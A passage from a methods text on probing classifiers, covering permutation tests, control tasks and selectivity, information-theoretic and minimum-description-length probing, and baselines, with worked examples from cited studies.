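Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, applied this procedure to brain recordings from sleeping people. Their classifier had to distinguish responses to an odour from responses to an odourless control. For each person and condition, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation after every shuffle. The effects were modest, and none was significant after they corrected for 24 group-level tests.

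They also used the same folds for the true and the shuffled labels, which removes one source of random variation. But they had stratified the folds by the true labels, so after a shuffle the folds no longer have equal shares of each class. This can push the shuffled scores slightly below chance and make the true score look better than it is. Stratifying again after each shuffle avoids this problem.

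The computation is manageable for most probes. The nested cross-validation described earlier takes 4,206 fits, so 1,000 shuffles would take about 4.2 million. At a hundredth of a second per fit, that is just under twelve hours on one processor.

### Shuffling related items

The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the activations carried no information, every shuffled version of the labels would have been as likely as the true one. Related items violate this assumption, as well as the assumptions of random folds.

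In Bogdan's relatedness experiment, a probe will usually make the same prediction for both orders of a word pair. If it always does, its accuracy depends on 60 independent predictions rather than 120, and the standard deviation at chance is 6.5 points. Shuffling the 120 labels separately would often give the two orders different labels, and the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of only about 4.6 points. An accuracy of 58% would then have a p-value of about 0.04 instead of the correct value of about 0.11. The researcher avoids this error by shuffling the labels of the 60 pairs and giving both orders of a pair the same new label.

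Schreiber and Krekelberg found the same problem in their simulated brain recordings, where neighbouring time points have similar signals and usually the same label. Shuffling the labels of single time points led to too many false positives. When they shuffled whole blocks of labels, 5% of the noise data sets were significant at the 0.05 level, as expected.

If the labels differ within a group, the researcher shuffles them inside each group. With Yen's matched pairs, for example, the researcher would toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels.

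The number of groups limits how small the p-value can be. With six groups, three of them positive, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. The true assignment is one of them, so p cannot be lower than 1/20, no matter how many texts each group contains.

### Testing many layers at once

A researcher who tests every layer at the 0.05 level will probably get at least one significant result by chance. When Hai and Li ran sets of 24 tests on noise without correction, between 83% and 95% of the sets contained at least one false positive.

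The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction is slightly less strict, because it multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Both require many shuffles. For one of 28 layers to be significant at the 0.05 level after correction, its p-value must be below about 0.0018, which takes at least 559 shuffles. For one of Bogdan's 1,680 combinations, it takes about 33,600 shuffles.

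Testing with the maximum statistic needs fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher scores all layers with the same shuffled labels and records only the highest score. A layer's p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as high as its score with the true labels, with 1 added to both counts as before. If no layer carries any information, the probability that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is at most 5%.

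This method also accounts for how similar the layers are. With 150 positive and 150 negative items, the significance threshold is an accuracy of about 55% for a single layer chosen in advance and about 58% for the best of 28 independent layers. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the threshold for the best layer would be about 57%, because a lucky score would have fewer chances to occur. The researcher does not need to know the correlation, since the shuffled scores have it too.

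However, the scores must have a similar spread at chance. Scores from layers probed with the same items and labels do, but scores for properties with different class sizes do not. An AUC based on 30 positive items varies much more than one based on 150, so most of the maxima would come from the rarer property. Dividing each score's distance from 0.5 by its standard deviation under shuffling puts the properties on the same scale.

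### Random directions as a comparison

Shuffling the labels shows what scores to expect if the labels were unrelated to the activations. This may not be the most relevant comparison for a probe trained on one task and applied to another. Yen wanted to know whether the probe for passages that contradict the model's knowledge also works when the model rewrites a text.

Yen gave the model biographies in which one year had been changed, and instructed it to split them into separate claims and correct any errors it could identify. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. Yen then applied the probe to the last token of each claim without further training. At the last layer, 28, the probe distinguished the two kinds of claims with an AUC of 0.98.

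Shuffling the labels of 108 and 62 claims should give an AUC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases, according to the AUC formula. Yen tested 21 layers using the maximum statistic and 2,000 shuffles, and got a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

Yen also replaced the probe with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, 95% of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The range was similarly wide in the other layers, which means that many of the probe's high scores there were no better than those of a random direction. At layer 19, for example, the probe's AUC of 0.91 fell just inside the range.

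After Holm's correction over the 21 layers, the result depended on how Yen drew the directions, with 2,000 of each kind:

- When every entry of the direction came from the same Gaussian distribution, only layer 28 was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.02.
- When the directions had the covariance of the activations used to train the probe, the result was the same, with a corrected p-value of 0.01.
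- When they had the covariance of the activations at the claims, no layer was significant. The corrected p-value for layer 28 was 0.15.

Directions of the last kind point mostly along dimensions in which the claims vary a lot. They are more likely to separate the claims than directions that ignore the covariance, so they are harder to beat.

A third comparison keeps the claims and their labels but trains new probes on shuffled labels from the original task.

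| What the researcher randomises | What the test asks | Yen's result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the new claims | Are the probe's scores related to these labels? | Yes, in at least one layer |
| The direction | Does the probe do better than an arbitrary direction? | Only in layer 28, for two of the three kinds of direction |
| Labels in the probe's training data | Did the probe learn something from the original task that helps with the new one? | Undecided |

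The comparison with shuffled training labels is inconclusive because Yen used only 100 shuffles for the corrected test. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.01, or 0.21 after correction for 21 layers. The comparison could have reached significance with 419 or more shuffles. It is the best suited to testing the claim about transfer, because the shuffled probes are trained in the same way as the real one, except for the labels.

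For an ordinary cross-validated probe, shuffled labels are usually the right comparison. If most random directions separated edible objects from others, edibility would be very easy to decode, but the particular direction found by the probe would deserve little attention. Comparing the probe with random directions matters when a researcher makes a claim about one direction, such as that it carries over to a new task.

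### Why an untrained direction can score far from 0.5

The AUC of random directions, chosen without using the labels, is close to 0.5 on average, but the AUC of a single random direction may not be. For Gaussian scores, the earlier formula AUC = Φ(ratio/√2) depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio along a direction w. Hai and Li state it for any w, trained or not.

Suppose an activation has two entries, both with a within-class standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 4 apart in the first entry and equal in the second. Along a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the ratio of the difference between class means to the standard deviation is 4 cos θ. At 60 degrees the ratio is 2 and the AUC is 0.92, while at 120 degrees the ratio is −2 and the AUC is 0.08. Only directions within about 14 degrees of 90 degrees have AUCs between 0.24 and 0.76, so an angle drawn at random gives an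 AUC outside that range 84% of the time.

A random direction with thousands of entries is nearly at right angles to any given axis, but it can still get an extreme AUC. The scores depend mainly on the dimensions in which the activations vary most. If the classes differ mainly along a few of these dimensions, the other entries contribute little to the mean difference or the spread, and the two-entry example is a fair approximation. Yen suggests that this explains the wide range for the biography claims but did not test it. This explanation fits the finding that probes trained directly on the claims had AUCs of at least 0.98 in every layer.

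The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so an AUC of 0.08 is as likely as one of 0.92. A fixed direction keeps nearly the same AUC when the researcher collects more data of the same kind. Yen had the model regenerate all the claims five times with some randomness, and the standard deviation of the probe's AUC at a given layer was only 0.004 to 0.025. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but a random direction would have been just as consistent.

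A trained classifier's predictions can also be reversed on new data. Mari and colleagues trained one classifier to tell from brain recordings whether people were looking at painful or neutral scenes. Its cross-validated accuracy was 80%, but on 51 new people it averaged 28% and was below the threshold for every one of them. They suggest that noisy recordings and the passive task may have contributed to the poor result. But noise would bring the accuracy close to 50%, so the classifier must have picked up something that was related to the type of scene in both groups but in opposite directions.

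Yen's tests against random directions are two-sided, so they measure how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction. A test that looks only for high scores would treat 28% the same as 50%. A two-sided test suits a transferred probe because its sign may be reversed. For a cross-validated probe, a score far below chance more often points to a fault in the folds.

### When a score at chance is informative

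A score close to chance could mean that the layer does not carry the variable in linear form, or that the test was too weak to detect it. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a signal of a given size. For a fixed probe and equal numbers of positive and negative test items, detecting a true AUC of A requires approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 · (A − 0.5)²)

items. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. An AUC of 0.7 then requires 52 test items, an AUC of 0.6 requires 206, and an AUC of 0.55 requires 824. For a cross-validated AUC, the factor of 1.4 in the standard deviation nearly doubles these numbers.

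Hai and Li use this formula to find out when probes can detect a demographic attribute, such as gender, in a collection of texts. In the sentence pairs described earlier, a word always reveals the attribute, and all 24 of their probes, for six models and four attributes, separated the classes almost perfectly. In ordinary collections, many texts contain no such marker. Hai and Li call the share of marked texts the purity, α, and derive the highest AUC that any classifier can reach:

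AUC = α² · Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the best possible signal-to-noise ratio for the marked texts, which is the ratio of the LDA direction. Each term corresponds to one way of drawing a random text from each class. If 30% of the texts are marked, both are marked in 9% of draws, exactly one is marked in 42%, and neither is marked in 49%. With well-separated classes, the probe ranks the two texts correctly whenever at least one is marked. When neither is, it is right half the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore

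0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755

If the classes are less well separated, with s = 2, the limit is 0.65, compared with 0.92 on fully marked texts.

Hai and Li tested this by mixing 90 marked sentences with 210 neutral ones that had random labels. The 24 probes had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73, below the 0.755 that the best direction would give, because a probe trained on 300 texts does not find that direction exactly. Nonlinear classifiers did no better. Over several purities, the median AUC of an SVM with a curved boundary was 0.068 lower than the linear probe's. An AUC of 0.7 can therefore come from a model that separates the attribute perfectly wherever a text mentions it.

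The next table gives the number of texts needed for 80% power when the classes are well separated.

| Share of marked texts | Highest possible AUC | Held-out texts needed | Texts needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 62 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 229 | 448 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 868 | 1,700 |

These numbers are minimums because they are calculated for a researcher who already has the best possible probe. In simulations with a known signal, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the share of marked texts that the theory predicts. When the signal is weak, halving the share of marked texts quadruples the number of texts required, so a trained probe might need four to six times as many texts as the formula gives. An AUC of 0.51 from an audit of 200 texts with 5% marked reveals almost nothing about the model. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result "underpowered" rather than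 "unbiased".

### The assumptions of the purity law

The law assumes that the activations of marked texts form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with the same covariance. Neutral texts have random labels, and their activations form a third cluster with that covariance, centred halfway between the other two. The share of marked texts must also be the same in both classes.

Hai and Li checked some of these assumptions. In 22 of the 24 cases, the neutral texts were reasonably close to the midpoint. The law also predicted how the AUC changed with the share of marked texts. They measured s once for each case on fully marked sentences, and the predictions for all other shares had a median error of 0.015 and a maximum error of 0.048.

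The assumption of random labels is the most doubtful outside such experiments. Hai and Li took probes trained to recognise gender from explicit markers and applied them to neutral sentences about professions. The probes separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. In a real collection, the label of a text about a nurse may well agree with the stereotype, so texts without a marker can still help the probe. When Hai and Li made the labels of neutral texts agree with the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC no longer fell to 0.5 as the share of marked texts approached zero, but stayed between 0.64 and 0.69. Counting markers would then underestimate the signal in the texts, and a probe could score well above chance in a collection where hardly any text mentions gender.

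The power calculation needs fewer assumptions and applies to any probe. In Bogdan's relatedness experiment, the 60 word pairs are the independent units. If half of the pairs are related and the probe makes the same prediction for both orders of a pair, a layer's true accuracy must be about 66% for a test to distinguish it from chance with 80% power, even without allowing for cross-validation. A layer that scores 52% in this experiment could easily have a true accuracy of 60%.

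A confidence interval shows how strong a signal could still be when a probe scores near chance. For an AUC of 0.52 on 1,000 held-out items with equal classes, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.56, which rules out all but a weak linear signal for that probe. For the same AUC on 120 independent items, the interval is about 0.42 to 0.62.

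## Whether the score reflects the layer or the classifier

A score above chance shows that a trained classifier can predict a variable from a layer's activations. But the classifier also learns from the labelled examples, so a high score may reflect the classifier as much as the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether accurate probes read linguistic structure from the activations or just learn the task. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The layer might only give different words different activations, and the probe could then memorize each word's label.

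### Random labels for whole words

Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a made-up task. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in a collection of newspaper text, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers instead of attention. They built the control task as follows:

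1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both training and test sentences. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these tags, and score it on the test sentences.
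5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and match it to its tag. The ideal probe would act as a lookup table, guessing the most common tag for words missing from the training sentences. If 95% of the test words also occur in the training sentences and the most common tag is right for 13% of the others, the highest possible accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.13, or about 96%.

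| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the network with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it memorises random tags far better. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score, because the network could have reached a high score using little more than the identity of each word, although this does not prove that it memorised the real tags.

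The linear probe's 71.2% shows that it can also memorise a lot, presumably because a fairly small number of words make up much of any text. Hewitt and Liang made their networks more selective by using fewer hidden units, less training data or a weight penalty, although the right setting was hard to find. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. With an SVM, lowering C is the closest equivalent to a stronger weight penalty.

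Simple probes can also miss information. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The network with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the network scored even higher on the control task, 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative.

### Accuracy and selectivity favour different layers

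Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained recurrent network that used ELMo's trained word vectors as input. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Part-of-speech probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, where they are hardly more accurate than on the untrained network. But layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 are more accurate because they can identify the word more easily and use it as a clue to its part of speech.

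From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy on the real tags falls by 0.6 points and accuracy on the random tags falls by 6.0, so selectivity rises by 5.4. Layer 2 has higher selectivity only because words are harder to identify from it. This would favour layer 2 if the probe on layer 1 relied on word identity to predict the real tags. That is plausible, but the control task does not test it.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) confirmed this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave each distinct word a random tag and trained a logistic regression to predict the tags, which it did with 48.8% accuracy. When they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the same kind of probe reached only 35.8%. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when comparing two probes on the same layer. Between layers, a difference in selectivity combines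 a change in how well the probe reads the variable with a change in how well it can identify the input.

### When a control task falls to chance

A control task is easy to confuse with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of individual items. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can learn the label from some occurrences and apply it to others. This works only if the same words occur in the training and test sets. If every item has its own random label and appears only once, the training data contain no information about the test labels, so any probe's expected score is at chance.

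Bogdan's list of 300 objects is such a case, because each object appears in only one text. With equal classes, giving each object a random label would produce an expected accuracy of 50%, however well the SVM memorised the training data. His relatedness experiment uses 60 word pairs in both orders, so a control task could give each pair one random label. With shuffled folds, 84% of the test texts would have their reversed version in the training data. A probe that labelled all of these correctly and guessed on the rest would score 0.84 + 0.16 · 0.5, or 92%. If both orders were kept in the same fold, it would score 50%, so the control task would measure leakage.

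Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning that the inputs must recur. Some recent studies report selectivity from controls on which a probe could only score at chance. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied five variants of a model that answers questions about images. Each variant generates internal vectors, called latents, before it answers. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer letter, A to D, from either the activation that produces the answer or the last latent. For the control, they gave each of the 191 questions a random letter and ran the same five-fold cross-validation.

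Each question appears only once, so the control's expected accuracy is 25%, and selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus 25 points, plus noise. Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points at the answer position for all five variants, and conclude that the probe's capacity does not explain its accuracy. The control could not have shown otherwise, because cross-validation had already ruled out memorising individual questions, and a control with random letters cannot test whether the probe used some other regularity in the questions.

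Subtracting 25 points also makes the result look stronger than it is. The correct letters are unevenly distributed, with 71 A, 70 B, 27 C and 23 D, so always answering "A" is right 37% of the time. The lowest accuracy at the answer position, 48.7%, is only about 12 points above this baseline. The control's accuracy also varies by chance because its letters are drawn at random, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. For one variant, the probe on the latents was 41.9% accurate but the reported selectivity is below 10, so the control must have scored more than 31.9% by luck.

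Two other studies used shuffled labels and also got the expected scores. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), average accuracy on a three-way task fell to 0.332. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between texts, and its control probes stayed at the accuracy obtainable from text position alone. These checks can reveal faults in the procedure, but they do not measure how much a probe memorises recurring inputs.

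A control can also show that a score is too easy to achieve. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), one task was to name the colour of an object, and a probe's answer counted as right if the correct colour was among its ten best guesses. The data had only about eight colours, so a probe that had learned only which words are colours would have passed. For one Llama model, the real probe scored 0.82 and the control probe 0.88. The control did at least as well as the real probe in all six models.

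### Controls for position, and a case against controls

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the control task to a different recurring feature, an activation's position in a step-by-step solution. The researchers took an activation from a model's solution and inserted it into a prompt that asks the same model for an immediate answer. They trained probes to predict from the activation whether the model would then answer correctly. The model does so more often when the activation comes from early in a solution, so a probe could score well by estimating the activation's position and predicting the success rate there.

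The researchers kept each question in one fold, but every question has a first token, a second token and so on, so the same positions appear in both the training and test data. In their "origin" control, all activations at a given position share one random label. In their "within-position" control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between the activations and the labels.

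| Model and layer | Real labels (AUC) | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 tasks. The origin control shows that probes can identify positions to some extent. The within-position control is more useful for the claim about successful activations, because it estimates how much a probe gains from the real differences in success rate between positions. That gain is small, so position explains little of the average score. The real probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models at these layers, though by only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe's AUC was 0.524.

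By contrast, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not suit their experiment. They trained a linear probe for each letter to predict how often it occurs in a word, such as two for "p" in "apple". At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers. No word appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe would gain nothing by memorising words. Datta and colleagues are right that a control task with one random label per word would be useless here, because the probe would score at chance.

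However, using different words for training and testing does not prevent other kinds of memorisation. Only the experiment on individual tokens also uses different tokens for each. In the experiment on words, many test words may end in a token that also ends many training words. A probe could learn the usual number of "i"s in words with that ending and do better than chance on new ones. A control task that gives each final token a random label would measure how easily the probe can do this.

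Datta and colleagues also argue that the number identifying a token does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. But a probe can learn the typical count for an ending from the training labels, without information about its letters. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags, so linear probes can memorise too.

Any control task requires a choice between giving random labels to single words, pairs or triples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to follow what two small Pythia models learn during training. Its control gives a random label to each word when the probe reads parts of speech, and to each three-token sequence when the probe reads statistics about how often three tokens occur together. Longer sequences recur less often, so the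 control becomes harder to learn for reasons unrelated to the model. The paper scores probes for these statistics by R², the share of variance explained, which is negative when a probe predicts new items worse than their mean would. Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the probe's score on the real task, so selectivities for words and for sequences are hard to compare.

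### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a layer and learning the task. Let T be the label, R the activation, and H the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Their argument has four steps:

1. Probing aims to find out how much information a layer holds about the label. The natural measure of this is the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
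2. A probe's expected log loss on new items is never lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex it is.
3. The model computes the activations from the text, and computation cannot add information about the label. If different texts always give different activations, none is lost either, so the activations hold exactly as much information as the text.
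4. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the text determines the label, and would reveal nothing about the model.

In experiments on English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on the transformer BERT had a log loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, had a loss of 0.39 bits. BERT's advantage from context was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T).

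Step 3 relies on a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Only the claim that no information is lost requires different texts to have different activations. This condition fails at the word "An" in Bogdan's texts but is probably met at the nouns. If 60 of his 300 objects are edible, the label has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and any layer that gives each object a different activation contains all 0.72 bits for the objects on the list. Yet the accuracy of his probes varies between layers, so it must measure something other than the amount of information.

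The bound in step 2 is valid but can be very loose. In *Cosine Misleads*, one probe predicted the answer letter with 66.0% accuracy, far above the 37% from always answering "A". Its log loss was 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is higher than the 1.267-nat entropy of the letters. The bound is therefore zero, even though the activations clearly hold information about the answer. A probe can have a log loss this high if it is very confident in some wrong predictions. An SVM gives no bound until the researcher converts its scores into probabilities.

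Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT's activations held less information than fastText vectors in six of the eleven languages they tested, by up to 0.13 bits for Turkish. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's activations determine which word is present. The error occurred even though they trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. Real probes can therefore be imperfect enough to get the sign of a difference wrong.

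The first step is the most doubtful, and it is a choice about what probing should measure. Alain and Bengio had already distinguished the amount of information in a layer from its form, and linear probes measure the form. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define this ease precisely. Their argument therefore refutes the claim that high accuracy shows a layer has added information to the input, but not the claim that the layer has made the information easier to extract.

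They also object to control tasks themselves. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, so the random task is simpler than the real one. Maximising selectivity also favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorisation. The point about memorisation matters for a property like edibility, which depends largely on the particular kind of object. A probe that learns that apples, plums and bread are edible is not obviously flawed.

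### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, offers a way to define ease of extraction. Suppose an army intercepts encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. The theory therefore measures information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

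I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected log loss any predictor in V can achieve with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, I_V is the information a linear probe can use.

Computation can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. The earlier exclusive-or task, "edible or large, but not both", is another. If the four combinations are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the entries for edibility and size determine it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic regression can do no better than give every item a probability of one half, which has a log loss of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0. If a feed-forward block multiplies the two entries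 and writes the product to a new direction, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

A linear probe is therefore a poor estimator of mutual information but a suitable one for linearly usable information. Finding the best linear probe, for example by tuning C, still matters because a badly trained one underestimates what linear classifiers can do. With 250 training items and 3,072 dimensions, the estimate will probably be too low even after tuning. The choice of V also needs a reason. For linear probes, the usual reason is that the next block begins by computing weighted sums.

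### Counting the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can save bits by using a probe, but Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and, directly or indirectly, the probe.

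In the variational code, Alice sends the weights themselves, and pays more for weights that have to be precise. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends a first block of labels without a probe, and then both of them train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the cost is

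L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all later labels

where p(label) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label.

In a made-up example, 240 objects in two equally common classes are split into blocks of 30, 30, 60 and 120. Encoding the first block takes 1 bit per label for any layer.

| Layer | Bits per label in blocks 2, 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 | 30 + 21 + 24 + 36 = 111 bits |
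| B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.30 | 30 + 28.5 + 48 + 36 = 142.5 bits |

The probes do equally well on the last block, so a test after training on 120 objects would show no difference between the layers. Layer B has the longer code because its probe needs more examples to reach the same performance.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a network with two hidden layers. The online code lengths below are in thousands of bits. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,200 thousand bits.

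| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code showed the same pattern. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one random seed and on layer 2 with another, but the code was always shorter for layer 1. The code-length ranking also held across ten probe settings, although all ten were networks with one or two hidden layers.

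By this measure, parts of speech are easier to read from layer 1, while selectivity had favoured layer 2. The two results are compatible because the random tags take 200,000 more bits on layer 2 than on layer 1. Word identity is therefore harder to read from layer 2, and subtracting the code length of the real labels from that of the random tags would also favour that layer. Description length measures only how easily a probe can learn the real labels from a layer, so it seems better for comparing layers.

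The online code only requires training ordinary probes on increasingly large portions of the data. It needs predicted probabilities, so logistic regression is more convenient than an SVM. With a few hundred items, the result will depend on their order, so the researcher should average it over several shuffles.

### Embeddings, random weights and surface text

The mutual information argument makes it important to compare a layer with simpler sources of the same information. The most direct comparison is with the embedding layer, whose vectors contain nothing about context. Bogdan's data include this baseline, since the residual stream entering the first layer is the embedding. A high score on the embedding would not be surprising for a property of single objects, because classifiers can predict many semantic properties even from fixed word vectors.

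A randomly initialised model has the same architecture but no training, so its activations show what a probe can read after arbitrary processing of the input. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all weights above them with random ones. The table gives probe accuracy on four tasks.

| Task | Word vectors | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
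| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Type of named entity | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

Random layers still mix information from neighbouring words, which can help the probe. They account for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer gains over the word vectors for parts of speech, but only 1.7 of 10.5 points for types of phrase, so training matters much more for types of phrase.

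The result depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including the embeddings, to test whether the information comes from training at all. A probe with one or more hidden layers then predicted parts of speech with 47.9% accuracy, compared with 94.0% on the trained model. For a claim about a layer, the stricter baseline keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, which tests whether those layers contribute anything.

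The third baseline is a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, such as its length, its words or short strings of letters. In the earlier study of invented catalogue numbers, a classifier trained only on the numbers scored higher than the probe. For letter counts, word length is a natural feature to try, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

In *Cosine Misleads*, a baseline probe on the averaged activations of the question's tokens predicted the answer letter with 44% to 62% accuracy. The probes at the answer position were only 3 to 15 points better, much less than their reported selectivity of more than 25 points. The question's activations may already contain information from the image, so this baseline is stricter than one that uses only the words.

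A layer can add something useful even if its probe scores no higher than the baseline, because the two may make different errors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure of the information a predictor can use beyond what another variable provides. To estimate it, a researcher can train one classifier on the baseline features and another on those features plus the activations, then compare their log losses on the same test folds. In the catalogue-number study, this would show whether adding the activations improves on predictions made from the numbers alone.

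## Telling a stored variable from a correlated one

A probe that beats all of these baselines may still be reading a different variable from the one it was trained to predict. A probe trained on "edible" might instead be reading whether something is a plant, as in the earlier example, or whether it is natural or found in kitchens. Such a property is a confound because it correlates with the target in the data and could produce the probe's score by itself.

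### What "stored" means

Let T be the target variable, C the correlates that a researcher wants to rule out, and h the activation. T is stored in a layer, relative to C, if the activations still differ systematically with T among items that have the same values of C. In terms of mutual information,

I(T; h | C) > 0

where the information counts only if it carries over to new items. This condition is necessary because an apple and a pebble have different activations even in a layer that holds nothing about food. For a linear probe, the working test is whether some direction ranks new positive items above new negative items with the same C more often than chance.

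Edibility might be stored relative to naturalness alone, but not relative to both naturalness and being found in kitchens. A claim that a variable is stored should therefore list the correlates it covers. The target must also be able to vary among objects with the same values of C. If C included the object's identity, each group would contain a single object, so edibility could not vary within it. Edibility also could not vary within a group if C included the properties that constitute it, such as being digestible and not poisonous.

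### Decoding and representation

Philosophers usually ask for more than storage before they call something a representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the word for an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. They attack a principle that they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They reconstruct the case for the dictum from four claims:

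1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
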